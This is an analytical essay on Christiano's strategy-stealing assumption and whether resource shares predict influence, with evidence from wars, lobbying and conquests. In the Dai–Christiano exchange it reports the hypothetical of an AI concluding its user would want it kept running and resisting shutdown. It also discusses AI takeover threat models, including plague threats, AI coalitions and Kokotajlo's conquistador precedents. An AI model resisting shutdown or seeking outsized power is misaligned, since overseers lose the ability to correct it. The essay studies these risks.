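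If influence is the difference an actor's choices make to what happens, it includes the power to destroy. Someone who can burn down a forest has influence over the forest, but may not be able to achieve other aims. An arsonist who wants the forest gone can act alone, but one who wants money needs the owner to pay, so a forecaster should count what the owner would pay, not the value of the forest. In the singer's case, the power to cause 40 of damage without loss to herself raises her share by 20. A small group that could threaten everyone else's resources poses the same problem on a larger scale, and Christiano recognized this as a difficulty for his assumption.

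The other actors may also try to remove the threat instead of giving in to it. In the group of four, the other three eliminated the person with 10 guns because that person could do the most damage. An actor benefits from being able to destroy a great deal only if it can survive an attempt to disarm it, or if the others can't agree to try.

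## Can any actor copy a rival's strategy?

Suppose an AI system controls 10 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. A forecaster who counts resources would expect humans to keep about 90 percent of the influence over the future. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption leads to the same forecast, because it implies that humans can do as much with each unit of resources as the AI can. If the AI has strategies that humans can't match, the resource count understates the AI's influence.

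Mark Xu uses this 10 percent case in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*. Humanity splits into nine groups, each as powerful as the AI, and each group copies the AI. In his financial version, a hedge fund with $1 million accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor and splits the other $900,000 among nine smaller funds. These funds copy the competitor, so if it triples its money every year, they do too, and together they keep 90 percent of the total. The investor in his other example, whose money only doubled each year while a competitor's tripled, would have kept half of the total by copying the competitor.

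### Two obstacles to copying

Xu describes two things that could prevent humans from copying an AI's strategy. They may not understand it, just as a hedge fund may not know how a secretive competitor makes its money. Or they may understand it but be unable to carry it out. For example, a human Go player can know that the program AlphaGo searches through a huge number of possible continuations before each move, but be unable to do the same.

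A better understanding of a rival's strategy can make up for a lack of skill in copying it. A fund without machine learning engineers gains little from hearing that its competitor trains a model on past prices, but it could use the competitor's code and data. A fund with excellent engineers might only need to know that there is money to be made. Xu therefore sees interpretability research, which tries to work out how AI systems work internally, as a way to help humans copy them.

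In Christiano's version, humans don't have to watch the AI, because an aligned AI would use the same planning procedure to find its own plan. This deals with much of the first obstacle but not the second, since the best plan may require something humans lack or an action they refuse to take. Humans can't gain power from a plan to kill all humans, so Xu suggests copying the reasoning that led to the plan, not the plan itself. Humans might, for example, use similar reasoning to find a way to disable the AI's computers, but an equally good plan for humans may not exist.

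Timing can also matter. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a duel between two equally fast gunfighters. One decides to copy the other's strategy of shooting first, but by the time he sees it, he has lost. Another commenter replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone copies it after the fact. That is correct, since either gunfighter could have shot first. But humans might not know that they are in a duel. The first commenter was thinking of a hidden group with an attack that nobody could block. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that such a group would have a high chance of victory with 0.25 percent of the world's resources. If such an attack exists, a forecaster will learn very little from anyone's share of the resources.

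### Christiano's eleven failures

Christiano listed eleven ways his assumption could fail and commented on how serious most of them were. They fall into groups according to what gives the rival its advantage.

| Source of the advantage | Failure | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some aims are easier to build in | AI alignment | The most important failure |
| | Institutions with their own agendas | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
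| Humans have to stay alive | Human fragility | No overall estimate |
| Human values can change | Value drift over generations | Important in the past, but not a great worry now |
| | Manipulation of the people an AI serves | Easier to defend against than physical attack, but possibly at a higher cost |
| | Some values are easier to argue for | More important than fragility |
| Some actors will risk destruction | Threats in bargaining | No strong view, but could be a big deal |
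| | Recklessness | Not a big deal |
| Some actors coordinate more easily | Unity among AI systems | Probably not a big problem |
| Humans also care about the present | Other preferences | Probably small, but he is not confident |
| Unclear | Influence through simulations | Unlikely to matter much |

The last row refers to the possibility that many civilizations like ours exist inside computer simulations, and that part of our influence comes from affecting the results. Christiano saw no obvious way for this to break the assumption.

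### Aims that are easier to build in

If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for an actor who wanted paperclips and would be useless to everyone else. Two actors with equal budgets and equally good engineers would then have very different amounts of influence, purely because they wanted different things.

Institutions could create a similar imbalance. If large groups of people work much better toward targets that are easy to measure, a society may end up pursuing elaborate versions of those targets. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks institutions are worse than people at defending their own agendas. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to produce wages and dividends, which serve human aims. Bureaucracies can drift further from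 what anyone wants, but they seem much worse at acquiring resources.

Developers may also be able to build AI systems that try to do whatever their users want but are better at some tasks than others. Hubinger's measure of compatibility with strategy stealing addresses this case by scoring an AI system, in bits, against random picks from the best actions. A method of building AI systems is compatible if the scores vary little between goals.

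Hubinger adapted this from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's formula for single actions. If a random action has a 1 in 1,024 chance of serving a goal at least as well as the chosen one, the chosen action scores 10 bits. Both versions require a probability for each possible action. Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives simple plans more weight than complicated ones. A system then scores more bits for achieving a goal that needs a complicated plan, but the prior can give odd results. One commenter pointed out that a plan trillions of pages long would count as simple if it were written in a prominent place in a very simple universe, because a short description of where to find it would be enough to specify it.

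The scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a method produces equally good planners for every goal, and each planner's code includes a description of its goal. If the planning part contributes 10 bits and the descriptions of two goals contribute 2 and 8 bits, the scores might be 12 and 18. Their standard deviation is 3 bits, although the method works equally well for both goals. Hubinger agreed with a commenter that the measure should correct for the length of the description, which would make both scores 10 here.

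Goals that are too easy cause a different problem. If the best 0.1 percent of actions all serve a goal equally well, a system that picks any of them does as well as a random pick from the top 0.1 percent, the top 0.01 percent or any smaller fraction. The formula then gives no finite score, and a mediocre system can look extremely capable.

Hubinger's definition also leaves open which goals to include. He proposed the ones we might actually want AI systems to pursue, but didn't list or weight them. Without weights, a method that serves 99 commercial goals equally well but does badly at one that matters more than all of them would have a low standard deviation. He also deliberately defined compatibility for a single AI system or training method, so a good score rules out only one reason humans might fail to match a particular rival and doesn't show whether they could match it.

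### An AI that defers to its user

Wei Dai saw a more basic problem in Christiano's approach. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, which in this discussion meant that they respect their users' short-term preferences, including the wish to stay in control. In a comment on Christiano's post, Dai argued that corrigibility is in tension with competing over the long term. Users make mistakes, and an AI that defers to them will do worse than one that works out a person's real goals and plans how to achieve them with superhuman skill. A user might, for example, fail to understand a complicated strategy worth copying. Dai thought it unjustified to treat successful copying as the default without a detailed account of how an AI could both defer to its users and compete.

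Christiano replied that he meant a preference something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want," rather than a narrow one such as an instruction to start a car company. A user's AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources were worth having would reflect everything unaligned AI systems knew about this. If the user and the AI both understood that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by gathering them too.

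Dai answered with the example of a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human may know that the AI is taking up better positions but not know how to do the same. The human can keep up only by handing every move to another AI that plays directly to win.

Dai also suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano explained that he meant what users would prefer on reflection, which may differ from what they currently say. Dai pointed out that an AI might then decide that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and resist when the user tried to switch it off. Christiano thought that a well-calibrated AI would be right on average in such decisions, though he accepted that people might want to enforce corrigibility as a precaution.

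Christiano's answer shows that an AI can serve someone without planning as badly as they do, if the AI judges what that person would want. Dai's chess player can then keep up by giving the AI control of the moves. A forecaster therefore can't assume that two users with the same AI and the same money will have equal influence. A user who insists on understanding every step will probably fall behind a rival who doesn't. Delegating everything avoids this problem, but the user then depends on the AI having understood them correctly.

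### Dependence on living humans

An AI that is supposed to do what a particular person wants needs that person alive, at least until they have worked out what they want and told it, whereas an AI that cares only about paperclips does not. The paperclip AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people depend on, and humans could not threaten it with a plague in return. Christiano noted that humans could also have an advantage, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He thought that, as a last resort, humans could put some people into storage and revive them later, but that this would almost certainly be unnecessary.

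A rival can also leave the person alive and change what they want. If an AI's aim is "whatever Paul wants", anyone who can manipulate Paul can redirect all the resources the AI controls. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions. But most people would find it much harder to live without other people than to avoid dangerous germs, so Christiano thought they might refuse to do this.

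Persuasion can favour some values over others even when no AI is involved. Christiano imagines a world where people are easier to win over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Supporters of the simple ideology can then gain more influence by arguing for it than supporters of subtler values can with the same effort. He ranks this above human fragility because it matters before anyone has built powerful AI.

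Copying a rival's strategy can also fail because values change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them, however rich he was. A noble who thought later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted had only to wait and help prevent civilization from doing anything rash. Christiano called these changes in values the most obvious and important way strategy stealing has failed in the past.

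The drift doesn't worry him much, mainly because he sympathizes with later generations, since he might well have been born into one, and because he owes his own values to earlier generations giving way to later ones. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, so that one generation would no longer have to hand over to the next. These are reasons to accept the drift, but they don't make the noble's land a better guide to whose aims prevailed.

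### The minority that threatens everyone

In Christiano's example of value-sensitive bargaining, 99 percent of the world's agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Christiano says the majority cannot copy this strategy.

Suppose the world is worth 100 units, each side values every unit equally, and without threats the majority would get 99 and the minority 1. If the majority thinks the minority would carry out its threat with probability p, it can expect 99(1 − p) units from refusing and 50 from giving in. The majority does better by giving in if p is above 49/99, or about 49.5 percent.

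A minority can demand less if its threat is less credible. If the majority thinks the threat has a probability p of being real, it would rationally give up at most 1 + 99p units. At a probability of 10 percent, the minority can get up to 10.9 units, nearly 11 times its share of the resources, even though the majority thinks the threat is probably a bluff.

The minority also has very little to lose. If it commits itself to the threat, it risks 1 unit for a chance at 50, so doing so is worthwhile as long as the majority has more than a 2 percent chance of giving in. If the majority made the same kind of threat and demanded all 100 units, it would risk 99 units to gain 1, so it would need to be more than 99 percent sure of success. The minority would also have no reason to give in, because it would get nothing either way.

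Nash's theory of threats, which assumes that both sides can make binding commitments, gives the even split directly. The minority gains half the difference between the two sides' losses, (99 − 1)/2 = 49, which brings its total to 50.

The calculation leaves out what happens afterwards. If the majority gives in, other small groups have a reason to make the same demand, and giving half to a second group would leave nothing for anyone else. A majority that expects this may refuse even when it would lose less by giving in once. It may also try to disarm the minority beforehand, which is easier if the minority needs large and visible weapons.

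### Recklessness

A side can benefit from caring less about destruction even if it makes no threats. Dai constructed a small game to show this. Two rivals, A and B, each value their own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. A values B's victory at 2, because A would still get some of what it wants, but B values A's victory at 0.

A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying both sides. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. We can solve the game by starting with B's turn:

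1. If B presses the button, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If it passes, it can expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. B would therefore press.
2. If A passes, it can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B will press. If A presses, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If it surrenders, it gets 2.

A surrenders, and B wins without anyone pressing the button. A had the same button and the first turn, so a count of their resources would rank A at least equal to B. If A placed no value on B's victory, A would press the button.

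Christiano had considered a narrower kind of recklessness, in which actors who don't care whether the world survives use productive but dangerous technologies. He didn't think this was a big deal, because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Few people try, but he thought enough do to make deliberate destruction the greater risk. Dai noticed that deliberate destruction was missing from the list, although some people might want it, for instance to end all suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

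### When a majority could copy but would rather not

Taylor's theorem protects a majority's share of a prize with a fixed total. Dai doubted that space would be such a prize, since rivals might use up resources racing to reach distant galaxies first. In his model, two actors each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can spend part of its half on the race, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. Each does best by spending half of what it has. Each ends up with 0.75 galaxies, and the race uses up a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources.

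Copying keeps the two actors equal here, but the same model gives a different result when the actors are unequal. If a majority owns 99 percent of the first galaxy and a minority owns 1 percent, the minority does best to spend everything it has, and the majority's best reply is to spend 0.09.

| | Majority ends with | Minority ends with | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority makes its best reply | 1.80 galaxies | 0.10 galaxies | 5.3% |
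| Majority copies the minority | 0.99 galaxies | 0.01 galaxies | 1% |

The majority can hold the minority to 1 percent by forming 99 groups that also spend everything, but it would lose 0.81 galaxies by doing so, while the minority would lose only 0.09. A majority that cares about how much it gets rather than its rank will let the minority's share grow. The minority's advantage is the weak form of Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side narrows the gap by fighting harder.

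How much this matters depends on the technology. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a tiny fraction of the available resources would be enough to send probes at close to the maximum speed, and that using more would add little. Dai replied that rivals could use more resources to build additional ships instead of increasing speed. Greenblatt also argued that once people had solved alignment, the total would be mostly fixed for those who care mainly about long-run resources. Neither claimed to have settled the physics.

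### Easier coordination

Some aims are easier to state precisely and combine with others, and Christiano thought AI systems might be especially likely to have such aims. Several AI systems could agree on an explicit compromise and then act as one, while humans, who don't yet know what they want, would have to find a way to govern whatever they produced together. Humans might then be unable to form 99 coalitions as efficient as the AI systems' single one.

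The damage depends on how much a coalition gains from unity. If unity doubles what AI systems get from each unit of resources, a coalition with 1 percent of the resources counts for 2 units against everyone else's 99, or about 2 percent of the total. If unity makes the coalition grow faster than everyone else, its share rises for as long as the faster growth lasts.

Christiano thought that humans had reasonable ways to coordinate too. For example, 99 people with 1 unit each could hold a lottery and let the winner control all 99 units. Each person's expected influence would stay the same, and the winner could act without negotiating. People could also divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly and decide later how to use them, or keep the right to vote against certain uses. These methods work best among people who trust each other. Someone who thinks the winner might do something terrible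 has good reason not to enter the lottery. Dai mentioned that the economist Robin Hanson considers governance hard. If it is, Christiano's solutions would be less reliable.

### Spending on the future and the present

Humans also want things for themselves now. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI puts in 1 unit and humans put in 9.9, so if influence is proportional to spending, the AI's share is

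1 / (1 + 9.9) = 9.2 percent.

Christiano rounds this to 10 percent. Humans have kept 89.1 units for other purposes, so they may not regard the result as a loss. But using who owns what to forecast the long-run future would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of nine.

He described this as a one-time advantage. Humans have 9.9 units set aside for the distant future, and from then on they can invest them as fully as the AI invests its own. The majority could even tax savers to recover what it had lost. A 90 percent tax on the AI's spending on the future would leave the AI with 0.1 units against the humans' 9.9, returning its share to 1 percent, provided that humans spent the revenue on the present.

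The advantage occurs only once if humans set the 9.9 units aside and leave them alone. Suppose they instead own everything jointly and consume 3 percent of their wealth every year, while the AI consumes nothing and earns the same return. The AI's share then grows every year from its initial 1 percent and equals the humans' share after about 150 years. Dai made the related point that the advantage might occur more than once if people's values are inconsistent over time. Each generation might intend to save but then spend a little of the fund.

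Dai also objected to treating a one-time loss as minor. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long run, losing part of it early could deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered. Christiano shared the worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. He was particularly concerned that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged on his list too.

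People may also object to some ways of acquiring resources, which could give an advantage to an actor without such scruples. Dai suggested that an AI might run programs that suffer because this is the most efficient way to gain resources, or precisely because humans would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that the second tactic was possible. He thought that if human scruples about such things are strong, the assumption probably fails unless the majority agrees to crush anyone who lacks them. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith asked more generally whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition with others.

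### A useful default or a false assumption?

After listing these failures, Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but was close enough to act on. Several readers drew the opposite conclusion. One reviewer thought the post had shown that the assumption was mostly false, because an unaligned side would have enough advantages to exceed its share of resources even under nearly ideal conditions. Another commenter agreed that humans would keep their share if they could match every AI strategy, but thought this condition was too far from true to be worth anyone's time.

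Other participants defended the strategy-stealing assumption as a way to organize an argument. They thought someone who invokes it is usually asking for a specific reason why it fails in a given case and an estimate of how much difference that makes. Dai thought Christiano was really proposing a research goal of making the assumption true. That goal would be worthwhile, he thought, only if it weren't too hard to achieve and success gave people most of what they wanted. Otherwise, people might do better to gain a large enough lead to prevent unaligned AI systems from arising, or to persuade governments to coordinate. Christiano said he had meant it as an assumption to use in arguments, but would be happy to have a separate name for the goal.

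For forecasting, the size of each failure matters more than the number of failures. Some have a limited effect, and a forecaster can correct for them by adjusting the resource count, as with cost-efficiency. For example, a coalition that is twice as efficient roughly doubles a 1 percent share, and an actor that saves ten times as large a fraction of its wealth as others raises that share to about 9 percent. But a believable threat to destroy everything, a decisive first strike or a lasting difference in growth can take an actor from 1 percent to half or nearly all of the total. A forecaster can't correct the count for these without already knowing that the actor has such an option, and in that case the option predicts the outcome better than the count does.

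Christiano also pointed out that a majority that can't copy a minority's harmful strategy has other choices, such as stopping the minority from carrying it out. For example, humans with 99 percent of the resources could prevent the AI from making a plague by keeping it out of every laboratory that could produce one. In that case, a minority may end up with less influence than its resources suggest. But the majority has to notice the danger in time and agree to act, and some of the failures on Christiano's list, such as manipulation and poor coordination, would make both harder.

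## Do resources predict who wins? Evidence from wars and lobbying

We can look for evidence about the strategy-stealing assumption in past contests, since nobody can check it against the long-run future. States have threatened and fought each other for centuries, and lobbyists have fought over many bills. In many of these contests, we know which side had more resources and which side won.

### Adding up a state's capabilities

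Political scientists most often count a state's resources with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* compares with several rivals. CINC covers military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each of these, an analyst works out the state's share of the world total. The state's CINC score is the average of the six shares, and the capability ratio compares the scores of two states:

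capability ratio of A = CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B).

Here are two invented states:

| Share of world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 6% | 1% |
| Military spending | 2% | 6% |
| Energy consumption | 2% | 5% |
| Iron and steel | 2% | 4% |
| Urban population | 5% | 1% |
| Total population | 7% | 1% |
| **CINC (average)** | **4%** | **3%** |

A's capability ratio is 4/7, or 57 percent, so A counts as the stronger state, even though B spends 18 times as much per soldier. Baldwin complained that politics had no accepted exchange rate between a tank and a vote. CINC sets a rate between its own components by weighting them equally, so 1 percent of the world's people counts as much as 1 percent of its military spending.

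Because the shares are fractions of world totals, a third state can change A's ratio even when neither A nor B has changed. Suppose a new state joins the dataset with as many soldiers, city dwellers and people as all the other states combined, but with no industry and a negligible military budget. This halves A's and B's shares of those three components and leaves the other three alone, so A's ratio falls from 57 to 48 percent.

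### Barely better than guessing

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A forecast gives the probability that each state wins and the probability of a stalemate. A common way to score it is with a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The penalty is 0.22 if the forecast gave that outcome 80 percent, and 2.30 if it gave it 10 percent.

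Suppose 80 disputes in 100 end in stalemate and each side wins 10. Someone who forecasts those percentages for every dispute, regardless of which states are involved, gets an average penalty of 0.64. A measure of power is useful for prediction only if it lowers that penalty. Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing.

They then used machine learning to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score from the same underlying data. It was "an order of magnitude better" at predicting outcomes than the capability ratio, which had predicted them very poorly. If the capability ratio removed 1 percent of the penalty, for example, a measure ten times as good would still remove only 10 percent.

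Because both measures use the same data, much of the ratio's failure must come from how it combines that data. Averaging hides the difference between a large, badly equipped army and a small, expensive one. Taking a ratio then hides scale. Two great powers with equal scores have a ratio of 50 percent, and so do two tiny states with equal scores, though the tiny states may be unable to reach each other. A learning algorithm can use these differences if they helped predict past disputes.

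The choice of measure also affects research on other questions. When Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 earlier analyses of pairs of states using DOE scores to control for power, the models usually fitted better, including on data not used to fit them. In another replication, they reversed a conclusion of Reed and colleagues (2008). With DOE scores, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement had most of the power.

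The DOE score meets the requirement that a forecaster can compute it before the contest, but only where there is a long record of similar contests to learn from. It also does little to explain why a state is likely to win.

### Gross and net resources

Some researchers adjust measures of resources before combining them. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018; see also the exchange in Pomeroy and Beckley, 2019) that standard indicators count gross resources when they should count net ones. A government has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can use resources abroad, so gross figures make poor, populous countries look too strong. China, for example, lost the Opium Wars even though its economy was larger than Britain's.

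Beckley's simple substitute multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) proposed another, surplus domestic product, which *The Balance of Power and War* defines as GDP minus the cost of keeping the population at subsistence level.

Suppose country A has 100 million people who produce $2,000 each, country B has 20 million who produce $8,000 each, and subsistence costs $1,000 a person.

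| Measure | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $200 billion | $160 billion | 56% |
| Surplus domestic product | $100 billion | $140 billion | 42% |
| GDP × GDP per person (in relative units) | 400 | 1,280 | 24% |

Both corrections make B the favourite, though by different margins. Beckley's product uses wealth per person as a rough sign of how much a country has to spare and how well it can use it, rather than subtracting actual costs. He reported that his net measure predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators did. This supports adjusting resources for cost-efficiency, at least among great powers, but his measure still describes what a country could put into a war rather than what it will put in.

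### When the weaker side wins

In wars between very unequal sides, which should be the easiest to predict, the weaker side has won more often than Tullock's formula with m = 1 implies. The formula gives a side outweighed ten to one a 9 percent chance of winning. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) studied conflicts in which one side outweighed the other by at least ten to one in armed forces and population. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, the sample covered 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998, and the weaker side won nearly a third of them.

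The weaker side's success also grew over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a reading note on his later book, gives percentages that work out as follows:

| Period | Conflicts | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 35% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51% |

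Arreguín-Toft explained these results by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, as in a conventional battle. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to keep fighting, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and wait for the invader to lose patience. He opens with the example of Muhammad Ali's 1974 fight against George Foreman. Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman, the harder puncher, wear himself out hitting him, then knocked him out in the eighth round.

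In Arreguín-Toft's data, the stronger side won about 76 percent of conflicts in which both sides took the same approach, direct or indirect. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won about 63 percent. He concluded that the pattern did not depend on regime type or weapons technology.

Weaker sides might therefore be winning more often simply because more of them choose the opposite approach. But if these percentages held in every period, weaker sides would have won about 8 of the 34 conflicts before 1850 even if none of them had chosen that approach, and they won only 4. Such a small sample could produce this gap by chance, but something else may also have changed, such as how much foreign help rebels could get.

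It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from strategy itself. Guerrillas need places to hide and villagers willing to feed them, so the weak sides that fight this way may already have advantages that a count of soldiers leaves out. The stronger side may also be fighting for something it doesn't need. In Hirshleifer's model, it would then commit only a small part of its resources.

It can also be hard to decide who won. The overview of Arreguín-Toft's book contrasts the Soviet Union's defeat in Afghanistan after a decade with a US victory there within months in 2002, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. To use his finding, a forecaster would have to predict each side's strategy, whether either would change it, and how long both were willing to continue.

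### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to take the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there.

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, uses these cases to argue against a claim he had heard from Christiano and others. As he summarized it, an actor needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world, so it must either start with a great deal of power or grow much faster than the rest for a while. Kokotajlo replied that small groups had taken over large regions without doing either, thanks to better technology, better strategy and knowledge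 their opponents lacked.

The most obvious objection is that the groups weren't small. Kokotajlo himself says that local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, so if the other 2 percent were 500 Spaniards, the army had 25,000 soldiers. Many of the allies were enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. On this view, one large coalition defeated another, and counting only the Spaniards understates the winning side's resources by a factor of 50.

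Kokotajlo considers Cortés's recruitment of local soldiers part of his argument. Cortés made other people's soldiers his own during the war, and soon sent armies of local troops against neighbouring empires. An inventory of resources taken in 1519 would have assigned those soldiers to other actors. It would also have been a bad guide to whose aims prevailed, because the Spanish crown ended up ruling the allies as well as the Aztecs.

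Disease is a stronger objection, at least for the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before its fall, and an epidemic may have killed the previous Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that disease could not have been essential, because it played no part in Afonso's success. Afonso's success does show that a small force can seize valuable positions, but he took ports, not the large inland states behind them, so it is weak evidence that Cortés could have taken Mexico without smallpox. Europeans took much longer to conquer most of Asia and Africa, where disease did not weaken their opponents in the same way.

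Kokotajlo also chose three successes. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of his expedition made it back to Spanish territory in Mexico. Even Afonso, whose plan Kokotajlo describes as complete by 1513, failed to capture Aden that year. One genuine success is still enough to refute the claim that a small force can never take over a large society. But to estimate how likely a small force is to succeed, we also need to know how many tried and failed.

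In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had read more history since writing the post and had not changed his overall opinion.

### Rich allies on both sides

Disease and disputed death counts complicate the evidence from lobbying less than the evidence from wars. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues observed in *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) that popular accounts of lobbying tend to concentrate on organizations' budgets and campaign contributions. The same five political scientists tested this view in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008). According to Leech and Pfaff, the team picked 98 lobbying issues in Washington at random and followed them for four years, which avoids choosing only famous victories.

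The groups with the most money were usually not the most likely to win. According to the book's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Part of the explanation is that groups rarely lobby alone. Suppose an insurer with $100 million and a patients' charity with $1 million support a bill, while a drug company with $80 million and a doctors' association with $2 million oppose it. If the bill passes, the winners and the losers each include one rich group and one poor group. A group's own budget therefore doesn't predict whether it won, even if the bill passed because its supporters had more money in total ($101 million against $82 million).

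This can't be the whole explanation, because totals for each side don't predict much either. Almost every debate had just two sides, and the one with more lobbyists, more political donations and bigger budgets won only half the time, according to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina research magazine. Baumgartner told the magazine that this didn't mean money was irrelevant, because he thought the political system was biased towards the wealthy.

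He and his colleagues thought that much of the bias was already in the law. Lobbyists almost always try to change or defend an existing policy, which reflects what earlier, often richer, lobbies won. A wealthy industry that got its tax break 30 years ago may now only need to prevent its repeal. Money could therefore have a large effect on how much an industry benefits from policy, but very little on whether this year's bill changes those benefits. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, so a forecaster would probably have done better by betting on the status quo than on the side with more money.

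The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the book with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared the views of 30 leading interest groups and 10 leading industries with public opinion on roughly 2,000 policy questions. The groups' and industries' positions predicted policy substantially better than the public's did. Both studies can be right. If nearly every serious fight has wealthy groups on both sides, wealth won't predict which side wins, but it may still predict who takes part.

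But the second study has a weakness Dahl would have recognized. Gilens and Page took their 30 groups from a list of organizations with a reputation for influence, and a group can build that reputation partly by supporting bills that were going to pass anyway.

### The contests that never take place

A small state that expects to lose a war usually gives in before the fighting starts. A list of wars may omit such cases, even though the stronger side's resources decided them.

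We can work out the effect with a simplified version of the model in Kenkel and Ramsay's *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (2016). Side A demands a share x of a prize worth 1. If side B accepts, it keeps 1 − x. If it refuses, they fight, and each pays a cost that the other can't observe. In the full model, states also choose how much effort to put into a war, but here we assume that A has a fixed chance p of winning.

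War gives B an expected 1 − p, minus its cost. B therefore refuses whenever its cost is less than x − p. Suppose A's own cost is 0.1, and B's cost is 0.2 on average and follows the exponential distribution that Kenkel and Ramsay assume. The chance of war is then

1 − e^(−5(x − p)).

If A demands more, it gets more when B accepts, but B is more likely to refuse. A's best demand is p + 0.1, or the whole prize if p + 0.1 is greater than 1.

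| A's chance of winning a war | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 100% | 39% |
| 99% | 100% | 5% |

If 1,000 disputes all led to war, half with p at 60 percent and half at 99 percent, the stronger side would win about 80 percent of them. In the model, only about 221 lead to war, and 197 of these are disputes with p at 60 percent, so the stronger side wins 64 percent of the wars that historians can record. In the other 779 disputes, it gets 70 or 100 percent of the prize without fighting.

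The effect occurs only because A cannot demand more than the whole prize. If it could, it would demand 109 percent of the prize when p was 99 percent, and the chance of war would be 39 percent in every row.

Lawsuits pose a similar problem. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle the clear cases and take the close ones to court. Under their assumptions, plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50 percent as both sides get better at predicting the verdict, whatever the legal standard. The better-funded lobby could win half the time for a similar reason. Poorly funded groups may campaign only when they have another advantage, such as public anger or a sympathetic committee chair.

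Selection may also exaggerate how often weak sides win wars. A weak state or rebel group with no mountains to hide in and no foreign backer has good reason to surrender early. Those that fight are more likely to have such advantages, so the 51 percent they won after 1950 doesn't mean a randomly chosen weak actor would have an even chance.

However, selection can't fully explain why the capability ratio predicts poorly, because the DOE score did much better on the same kind of recorded disputes. To find out how much resources matter when nobody fights, researchers also need data on settlements and on threats that nobody resisted. Kenkel and Ramsay treat military strength and the costs of war as functions of observable features of states, then find the values that best fit their model's predictions about both bargaining and fighting. Their estimates depend on states bargaining roughly as the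 model assumes.

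## Does skill outweigh budget when AI agents bargain?

An experiment can avoid the selection problem in records of wars and lawsuits, because the researcher decides who bargains with whom. The researcher can also give both sides equal resources and vary only their ability. This has become easy with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, because the researcher can swap one model for another and keep the goods, budgets and instructions the same.

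### A market among 69 colleagues

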